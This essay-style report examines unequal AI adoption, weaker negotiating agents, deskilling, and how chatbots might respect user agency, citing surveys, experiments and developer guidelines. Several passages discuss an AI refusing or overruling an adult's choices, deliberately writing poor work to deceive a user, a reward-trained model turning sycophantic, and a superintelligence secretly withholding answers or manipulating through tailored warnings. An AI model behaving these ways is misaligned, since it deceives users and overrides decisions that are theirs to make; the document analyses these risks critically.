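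Language also keeps some people from using AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 54,841 regular users of a free Microsoft chatbot in 2024. Where the chatbot handled local languages poorly, a disproportionate share of conversations were in English, which suggests that people who spoke only a local language were less able to use it. This barrier is already falling. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that have become better at Asian languages. A superintelligence could presumably speak any language with enough surviving text or speakers, but people would still need electricity and an internet connection to use it.

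Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork made up a larger share of AI use in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. This is a hopeful contrast with the early years of the internet, which disadvantaged users tended to use more for entertainment. But schoolwork includes copying answers, which can leave students knowing less, and early users in a poor country may be mostly students.

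### Who stays away in rich countries

About half of American adults (51%) never use chatbots, according to *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. The share was 34% among adults under 30 and 77% among those 65 and over. Few non-users felt they were missing anything. Asked for major reasons they didn't use chatbots, 60% chose lack of interest, 54% worries about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers, while 29% said they didn't know how to use one. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year, and another 16% somewhat likely.

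Better AI would weaken the objection about accuracy, but privacy might become a stronger objection, because an agent that negotiates someone's rent needs information about what they earn and how badly they want the flat.

*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey to distinguish people who refuse AI from those who have just never used it. The 7,209 adults surveyed reported whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The share who said yes rose from 39% in the lowest-income households to 76% in those earning $150,000 or more, and from 42% among people who had not been to college to 80% among those with a graduate degree. Of the non-users who gave a clear answer, 32.4% had chosen not to use AI. Since non-users made up 42.9% of the weighted sample, people who refuse AI were at most about 14% of adults.

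Income and education strongly predicted who used AI but hardly predicted who refused it. Among non-users, women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have refused it, and people who worked remotely were about 10 points more likely than those who didn't. Ford and Ford suggest that some remote workers may be rebelling against a technology that threatens their jobs. They conclude that courses in using AI might reach people who have never had occasion to try it, but would be unlikely to persuade those who have considered it and refused.

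However, some people's lack of interest in AI is not a free choice. A warehouse worker, for example, may see no use for a chatbot because the job offers none. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes a British survey of 1,061 people in March 2025, in which 58% of those who called themselves working class saw AI as a threat, compared with 33% of the middle class. Among non-users, 49% saw AI as a threat to their jobs, compared with 18% of frequent users. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people in threatened jobs avoid it.

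AI systems may also suit non-users badly. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rely mainly on conversations and ratings from existing users. Its case studies with non-users found needs that differed from those of current users. If developers don't learn about those needs, each new model may improve most for people who already like the previous one.

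### What a weaker agent costs

Someone who uses AI every day may still have a worse agent than the person on the other side of a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what difference this makes in a second-hand market among 69 of the company's San Francisco employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

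The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants exchanged the goods. Participants answered a survey about all four results before they learned which market was real or that some agents had used a weaker model.

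In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People didn't seem to notice the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

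Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and three of the four markets involved imaginary sales. Opus may also have chosen better deals to pursue, in which case the price figures overstate its skill at haggling. But companies dealing with strangers would have more reason than these colleagues did to exploit a weak agent.

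Simulations provide evidence of the price advantage. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer markets, where larger versions of the Chinese model Qwen got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

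How much a superintelligent agent could gain from negotiating with a weaker one depends partly on the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. If a bicycle's owner would accept $30 and a buyer would pay up to $80, the seller's superintelligent agent can't get more than $80, provided the buyer's agent knows that limit and keeps to it. But the superintelligence might convince the buyer's agent that the bicycle is worth $120. The danger is greater for things whose value is hard to judge, such as an insurance policy, where the buyer might not discover the mistake for years.

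### Knowing how to instruct an agent

Instructions mattered little in Project Deal. People who told their agents to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell and did not pay less. They sold at higher prices, but almost entirely because they had asked for more in the first place. In an experimental market where people wrote the instructions themselves, however, *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results depended heavily on who had written them and varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. The study calls the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its user wants "machine fluency", and suggests that this could become a new source of inequality.

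The interviews may explain the difference. Anthropic's employees did not have to write good instructions, because Claude asked them what they wanted and the researchers built the instructions from their answers. If so, machine fluency should matter less as AI improves, though it would still matter whether people knew what they wanted. A very capable agent could ask better questions and notice when an answer didn't make sense.

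### A contest for one prize

Two hypothetical graduates, Leah and Tom, are applying for a job worth 100 to each of them. If neither uses AI, each has a 50% chance of getting it and can expect 50. Using AI takes money and time worth 10. If only Leah uses it, her chance rises to 80%, so she can expect 80 − 10 = 70, while Tom can expect 20. If both use it, their chances are even again, and each can expect 50 − 10 = 40.

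| | Tom doesn't use AI | Tom uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leah doesn't use AI | 50 each | Leah 20, Tom 70 |
| Leah uses AI | Leah 70, Tom 20 | 40 each |

Leah gains 20 by using AI whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. So both use it and end up with 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if neither had used it. The same problem arises wherever people compete for a positional good, which is something whose value to its holder depends on others having less of it. First place in a class is an example, because AI can change who gets it but only one student can have it.

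Inequality between those who use AI and those who do not is already starting to appear among job applicants. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes employers whose AI agents score and reject applications before a person reads them, and applicants who use AI to fit their CVs to each job description. Someone who writes every application without AI now competes with people who can send twenty tailored ones in an evening.

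The outcome changes if preparing with AI also teaches each user skills worth 30, whoever gets the job. If Leah and Tom both use it, each can now expect 70, compared with 50 when neither did. If Tom alone refuses, he still gets only 20, so refusing now loses him 50 rather than 20. The skills make the contest less wasteful, but they also put more pressure on anyone who would rather not use AI.

Tom would be no worse off than before AI if enough of the new value reached him anyway. If Leah's AI found openings worth 30 and she passed them on to him, he would have 50 again. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such benefits are possible. In the experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In some games, they could let an AI make offers and decisions for them. The researchers report that these agents increased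 the gains of unassisted players by 21.6%, because the AI proposed trades that were good for both sides, while people tended to stick to cautious, even swaps.

The improvement for whole groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone in those games could have used the AI, so the unassisted players did not lack access to it. The games also involved trading chips, which can benefit both players, so the result may not apply when applicants compete for a single job.

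A superintelligence would probably create enormous new value, and much of it would reach people who refused to use it. A woman who had never spoken to an AI could still take a drug that an AI had discovered. She might be healthier and richer than anyone alive today and still lose nearly every contest with people who used AI. Losing would matter much more if the contests decided who could live near her children than if they were for trophies.

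### Whether refusal stays a free choice

Even if nobody is forced to use AI, its spread could make life harder for people who don't. Cars had this effect in the countryside. As more families bought one, many bus routes and village shops closed, and people without a car found daily life harder than it had been for their grandparents, who had no car either. Sharp and colleagues warn that people without AI agents would be at a disadvantage if governments designed public services around them. An office that received nearly all its claims from agents, perfectly filled in, would have little reason to keep a counter open for the few people who came in person.

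People could then legally refuse to use AI, but refusing would put them at a disadvantage. This disadvantage need not involve domination in Philip Pettit's sense, because there may be no single person or company behind it. It would come from thousands of separate decisions by applicants, shops and offices that have nothing against people who refuse. It would therefore be harder to complain about or reverse than an order to use AI.

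Scruples about using AI can put people at a disadvantage. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) cites a study of 595 business students in Norway, where men were 25% more likely than women to be heavy users of AI. The gap was widest among the highest-performing women, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in how students saw AI, including whether they thought using it was cheating. Women who avoid AI for that reason could get lower grades if they are marked against classmates who don't consider it cheating.

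People can refuse AI more easily in a group. The Amish in North America have done without cars of their own for generations, helped by owning farms and workshops and by having neighbours who live the same way. A retired teacher who refuses alone has no such support. Groups can also agree on rules. Leah and Tom, for example, would both be better off if the employer banned AI from applications and could enforce the ban. The employer can't tell whether AI wrote a letter, but it could ask both of them to do an hour's work in its office. For public services, the simplest protection is to keep the option of dealing with a person, even after most people have stopped using it.

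Even then, people could refuse only to use AI themselves. Their bank, doctor and landlord would still use it to make decisions about them.

### Do beginners gain the most?

AI could also make people more equal, because in several workplace studies it helped the least experienced workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as they received an AI assistant. According to Imas, productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30 to 35% among less experienced workers. The best workers barely got faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites similar results for professional writing, where less skilled writers saved the most time, and for programming, where output rose by 26% on average and by more among programmers new to their jobs.

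In a randomised experiment, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, 2026) found that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education. When everyone worked without AI again, the less educated kept part of their gain, but a sizeable gap returned, so much of the narrowing depended on continued access to AI.

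AI can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers when people have to choose what to use it for. In a trial that Imas describes, 640 small business owners in Kenya could ask an AI mentor for advice on anything they liked. Access to the mentor made no difference on average, but the more successful owners' revenues rose by over 15%, while the less successful did about 8% worse. The AI gave both groups similar advice, but the struggling owners brought it harder, more open-ended problems, on which its advice was less useful.

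Imas thinks the evidence is mixed because most experiments give everyone the AI, a suitable task and often some training, while outside experiments, people who are already ahead use AI more. In Denmark, for example, workers who took up ChatGPT had been earning more than others before it existed. He sees two possible futures. In "catch-up", prices fall, training spreads, and the gains for beginners begin to show across the economy. In "lock-in", early users build on their head start. A superintelligence would make catch-up more likely in one respect, because it could tell a struggling shopkeeper that she was working on the wrong problem.

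### When agents do the whole job

The studies in which beginners gained most were of people working with an AI tool. Sharp and colleagues think it is far from clear that beginners would still gain most if agents ran entire processes with little human input.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some early evidence from about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. The company counted a session as a verified success if the user's goal seemed to have been met and there was firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Novices at the task had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users of at least intermediate skill. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5 to 7% of the time. Yet people in other occupations did nearly as well as software professionals when they produced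 code (29% against 34%), which suggests that understanding the problem mattered more than being a programmer.

This suggests that agents can open a field to outsiders while still rewarding expertise. But Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Users also still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do. A superintelligence could make those decisions too, and the gap between novices and experts should then shrink.

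Closing the gap between experts and novices would not necessarily help the novices. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* treats a job as a set of tasks, each of which the worker either does or hands to the technology. In an invented example, a job consists of drafting and judgement. An expert produces 80 units of each and a novice 40, for totals of 160 and 80. An AI that produces 100 units of drafting raises the totals to 180 and 140. If it also produces 100 units of judgement, both totals reach 200, but the employer no longer has a reason to hire either worker because the AI does the whole job.

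Beginners might lose their jobs before experts do. Experiments usually give juniors and seniors the same task, but Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, notes that real firms give them different ones. A first-year lawyer drafts memos, which AI does well, while a partner looks after clients. AI could therefore make juniors better at their tasks and also remove the need to employ them. Sharp and colleagues cite studies showing that firms in industries exposed to AI hired fewer juniors while the number of senior workers held steady or grew, though studies of the whole economy had found little change.

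Those studies date from 2025. Giella reports that by the end of November 2026, American employers had cited AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts that year, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Employers choose which reason to give, and some may prefer to blame AI instead of falling sales, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

### Owners and everyone else

If AI did most of the work, it might matter less whether people used AI than whether they owned any of it. In an invented example, Rosa is an accountant who is expert at using AI agents, which save her £3,000 a year on rent, insurance and shopping. Her neighbour George has never used a chatbot, but he inherited farmland and shares in a chipmaker. If AI takes over accounting, Rosa loses her £40,000 salary and keeps her £3,000 of savings. George's shares may double in value even if he never uses AI.

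The divide between users and non-users could become a divide between rich and poor. Even if everyone could use the same superintelligence in their own language, and it asked such good questions that nobody needed skill to instruct it, some people could buy more of its work than others. A property company might pay for ten thousand copies to work on a lawsuit for a month, while a tenant could afford one copy for an hour. In a simple dispute over a deposit, an hour might be enough to find every good argument, and the company's extra spending would be wasted. In financial trading or the search for new drugs, more computing might keep improving results for much longer.

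Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an AI agent of reasonable quality, even if others have better ones or more of them. Such an agent would help a lot with things that everyone can have at once, such as good medical advice or a correctly completed benefit claim. It would help the tenant in a long lawsuit less, because her chances depend on how her agent compares with the company's, and it would not replace Rosa's salary.

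A society could tax the owners of AI or give everyone shares in it, and whether it would do so depends partly on how much influence ordinary people kept. In the meantime, the divide between users and non-users and the divide between owners and everyone else affect each other. Someone who uses AI skilfully in the next few years may build a business and become an owner, while someone who refuses to use it, or has only a weak system, may miss the chance. After that, the positions would be harder to change, because a person with no wages or savings could not buy a share in AI, even though a non-user could still start using it at any age.

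## How an AI would have to behave to leave people their agency

Taxes on AI, or shares in it, could spread its gains, but they would not change how an AI responds when someone asks for help. If someone asks for a love letter, the AI might write it, ask what they want to express, or suggest that they try a draft first. Developers influence that choice through training, and two of the leading ones have published their aims.

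### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a programmer asks for a bug to be fixed in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can say so but should then do it the programmer's way. It should also give weight to users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic.

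Askell and colleagues judge a person's dependence on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can reasonably leave the coding to Claude. This changes if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it is bad for them. When people come to Claude for emotional support, it should give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

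OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), aimed to maximise users' autonomy, mainly by letting them use and customise the AI as they wished. The company replaced that version on 29 October 2026. The new one, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes human agency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Letting people do as they like won't always strengthen that ability. A student who asks only for answers is making a free choice, but may become less able to act without the AI.

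*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that OpenAI wants neither a model that seeks immediate approval nor one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

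OpenAI also tests whether its models encourage emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, the company defines this as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life.

The models don't always meet the aims these documents describe. Anthropic acknowledges this about Claude, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports a similar admission from OpenAI.

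### Writing every message to a partner

In an invented example, Omar has been seeing Julia for a month. He finds texting stressful and asks a chatbot to write every message to her from now on.

If a man asked Claude to write a romantic message for him, Claude would probably do it, since his love life is his own business. But if he came back every evening, Claude would have some reason to doubt that he would endorse this on reflection, because few people want a partner to fall in love with someone else's words. Claude might therefore ask whether he would like help saying things in his own way, and keep writing the messages if he said no. Lecturing him each time would break Anthropic's guidance, which lists moralising and unnecessary warnings among the faults Claude should avoid (Askell et al.).

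Judging by the angry email example, OpenAI's model would probably do much the same. It could mention that Julia may expect Omar to sound the same in person as he does in his texts, and then leave the choice to him. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance would probably miss him, because he is attached to Julia and not to ChatGPT.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In Omar's case, it is hard to decide how soon and how often the chatbot should raise the matter, partly because the decision also affects Julia, who thinks she is getting to know him. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to the interests of people other than the user, and OpenAI's values include care for those affected. Both could justify raising the matter sooner than if Omar wanted help with letters to his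 bank.

The answer could also change if Omar used a dating app built on one of these models. Anthropic wants Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that use it, and Constantin reports that developers can change most of OpenAI's rules. The app's owners might tell the model to write messages without asking questions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it gave developers broad latitude because those who restricted users too much would lose out to competitors. Competition protects users much less from an app that helps too readily, because they may like the help.

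### Ratings that come too soon

Developers commonly train a second model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, then train the chatbot to write replies that this model scores highly. Suppose Omar's immediate rating is 9 out of 10 for a finished message and 6 for a reply that asks what he wants to tell Julia. A month later, after Julia has remarked that he is much duller in person than in his messages, he would give the finished message 4 and the other reply 8. If the company collects only the immediate ratings, it will train its chatbot to write finished messages.

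Real ratings show signs of this problem. Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations that could disempower them. OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded that the new ratings and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

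In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. To keep that commitment, it needs a way to measure benefit. A company could ask people months later whether the AI's help had been good for them, but its effects are small compared with everything else that happens to them. A trial needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the fall in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. By the end of a six-month trial, the company would probably have replaced the model.

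Such research is also intrusive. To find out whether the messages had helped Omar, the company would have to ask how his relationship was going. Ideally, it would also ask Julia, who never agreed to take part.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed that, before rating a piece of advice, people see a simulation of what might happen if they followed it. Someone advised to buy a television, for instance, would learn whether it had the feature they wanted before rating the advice. In tests that included shopping and restaurant advice, chatbots trained on these ratings served people better than chatbots trained on immediate ones. But a television purchase is much easier to simulate than a year with Julia. A superintelligence might be able to simulate both, though people would then be judging its advice by its own account of the consequences.

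### Showing people how they use AI

Developers can also try to change how people use an AI without restricting it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Their chatbot gave only guidance by default, but always gave the full answer when explicitly asked.

After each problem, some participants saw feedback that described how they had used the chatbot, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The feedback didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

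| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 65% |
| Chatbot only | 18% | 62% |
| Chatbot with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Chatbot with points | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot with both | 10% | 64% |

On average, the two chatbot groups without feedback asked for full answers on about 16% of problems and scored about 60% on the test. Feedback cut those requests to about 12% and raised scores to about 66%, averaged across the two groups that received it. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points affected either result. With feedback alone, 38% of people asked for a full answer at least once, compared with 39% with the plain chatbot, so feedback seems to have made people ask less often rather than stop altogether.

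The feedback didn't make practice feel harder. People who received only the feedback rated their mental effort at 7.2 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for those with the plain chatbot. But they had to read a message after every problem, and the system analysed each person's conversations, which people might resent in a tool they used all day. They might also stop reading the messages after a week. The experiment lasted one session, and everyone knew from the start that they would be tested without AI. An accountant who expects never to work without AI has less reason to care how much practice she is getting.

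People with the plain chatbot scored only 3 points lower than those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatbots did more harm in some earlier experiments. Perhaps people learned nearly as much here because the chatbot offered guidance first, so they had to ask for a full answer.

Other designs have drawbacks too. An AI tutor that withheld solutions kept Turkish students from doing worse in their exam, but Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. Students can also get round the restriction by opening another chatbot. In another study Maier and colleagues cite, an AI asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of supplying ideas. The ideas were just as good and people still felt they were their own, but found the work harder.

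None of these remedies relies on the AI making mistakes, so they could still work with a superintelligence. But they assume that people have some reason to want the skill, and a superintelligence would remove many of the practical reasons.

### Testing whether models support agency

Benchmarks can check whether models behave as their developers intend. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, which uses AI models to write requests from imaginary users and grade the replies. It scores chatbots on whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating people's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and keep social boundaries. The chatbots tested gave low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation, so a high overall score can hide a serious weakness. More capable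 models were not consistently better. The ranking is out of date, but the results give little reason to expect that models will support agency better as they become more capable.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and other sensitive subjects. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that after an update ChatGPT gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's own standards. The figure doesn't measure how users fared afterwards.

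All tests that grade replies share this weakness. A chatbot could score well for encouraging Omar to find his own words, even if he ignored the advice and copied the draft below it. Richardson and colleagues propose auditing how much of the attempting, failing and revising is done by the person or the machine. Such an audit of Omar's messages might show that he contributed only the request.

### When someone wants help that may harm them

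Suppose Omar listens to the chatbot's concern and still wants it to write everything. If it obeys, he may never learn to talk to Julia, but if it refuses, it overrules an adult about his own relationship. It could also write dull messages on purpose so that he gives up on it, but that would deceive him. Askell and colleagues forbid this, saying that Claude can decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons but should not pass off poor work as its best.

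In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide. OpenAI's advice about the angry email is similar. A warning is enough for someone who doesn't know about the danger, but Omar may already know about it and still ask for a message because it is eleven at night and he is tired.

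A superintelligence would have a stronger case for overruling Omar than today's chatbots do, because it could predict his regrets much better. He would also have good reason to take its advice. Taking that advice would still be his own decision, but the AI would be deciding for him if it withheld its help. On Joseph Raz's account of authority, even a better judge may have no right to make such a personal decision for him.

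A refusal from a superintelligence would also matter more than one from a friend. If a friend won't write Omar's messages, he can ask his brother. But if everyone relies on the same AI and it won't help, there may be nobody else who can do the job nearly as well, so its refusals would work much like laws that nobody had voted for.

Even a warning can become a way of controlling someone. A very persuasive AI might know many to mention Julia's feelings to Omar, and which of them would make him give in. One safeguard would be to give everyone the same short warning, like those on cigarette packets. This would leave Omar freer, partly because it would be less persuasive than a warning written for him.

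### Who decides how much help to give

The simplest way to respect people's wishes is to ask. An AI could ask Ana, the invented translator, whether she wants to get better at a task or just get it done. She might want to work out difficult sentences herself but have the AI handle her tax return. It would need to ask only once for each kind of task, which would spare her the constant questions that Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid.

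People can't always answer, though. Ben, who has used AI since the start of his training, doesn't know whether he would enjoy being good at translating. People also change their minds at bad moments. Omar might tell the AI in March to make him write his own messages, then beg it to write one for him after a quarrel in May. Odysseus expected the same problem, so he ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to steer towards the Sirens. If the AI held Omar to his March decision for ever, it would overrule him even after he had really changed his mind. It could instead let him change the setting whenever he liked, with the change taking effect the next morning. He would still have to write his own message after the quarrel, but the decision to keep or drop the rule would remain his.

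Developers could also choose a helpful default, since many people never change defaults. When an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that participation rose from 49% to 86%. An AI could offer guidance first, as the chatbot in the fractions experiment did, and give a full answer to anyone who asked. This interferes with people far less than refusing to answer, and less than deliberately making everyone's AI advice less accurate. But a few companies would be choosing the default for more than a billion people, and a company that made its users do more of the work might lose them to one that didn't.

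The case for firm limits is stronger when the user is a child. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults. Parents and teachers already make many decisions for children, partly so that the children will have the skills to make their own later. A school that let pupils get hints but not solutions from an AI would be doing the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to an adult who has decided not to learn algebra.

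Adults can still agree to limit their own use of AI. A profession might require its members to do some work without it, or a country might vote to keep it out of school essays and jury rooms. Such rules can stop competition in which everyone uses AI only because everyone else does. Like most laws, they also bind the people who voted against them, but those people can campaign to change the rules, which they could not do if an AI had privately decided what was good for them.

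### Leaving some problems to people

A more radical idea is that a superintelligence should leave some problems for people to solve. In one version, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that it stay in the background while people grow more intelligent. Hardly anyone would suffer if it left the classification of knots to mathematicians, but more people would die if it left cancer research to human scientists. The idea is therefore defensible mainly where the people harmed by slower progress have agreed to it.

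People's efforts can feel real even when they know that help is being held back. This often happens in games, and students are proud of solving a hard problem although the answer is at the back of the book. In the fractions experiment, people could get the full answer by asking, yet about 60% of those with the plain chatbot never did. On average, that group rated its mental effort during practice at 7.6 out of 9, the same as people who had no chatbot. But ten fractions are a small test, and a rating of effort does not show whether the effort felt worthwhile.

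Whether people keep their agency when an AI holds back help depends largely on whether it does so openly. In Go, the weaker player often starts with a few extra stones. A girl who beats her father with a four-stone handicap has really won, because both of them know the terms. If she finds out that he has been making bad moves on purpose, her earlier wins are spoiled too. A superintelligence that secretly left problems for people to solve would put all of them in her position. Even if the arrangement were open, people would have to trust that the AI wasn't secretly helping. A biologist with a lucky result might wonder whether the AI had arranged for her to read the right paper the week before.

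It also matters whether the AI already has the answer. Someone who solves a problem the AI has never worked on adds something that no human or machine knew, but if the AI solved it years ago and kept the answer back, the person has only caught up. Students don't mind catching up, because they expect it to prepare them for problems that nobody has solved. A fifty-year-old researcher who learned that an AI had been withholding the answers to the problems she had spent her career on might feel that she had been made a fool of.

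If the AI chose which problems to leave for people to solve, they would make discoveries only because it allowed them to, like the slave in Pettit's example whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. People would have more control if they chose the problems themselves and could change the list, though a single person with access to the AI could still use it to solve those problems and publish the answers.

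Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve individual agency and humanity's control over its future. Such a limit would avoid some of these difficulties, because the AI would be unable to solve some problems, and people who worked on them would not be relying on its restraint. But the limit would apply to medicine as well as to knot theory, so a patient whose illness only a stronger AI could cure would have good reason to want it lifted. Every developer capable of exceeding the limit would also have to comply.
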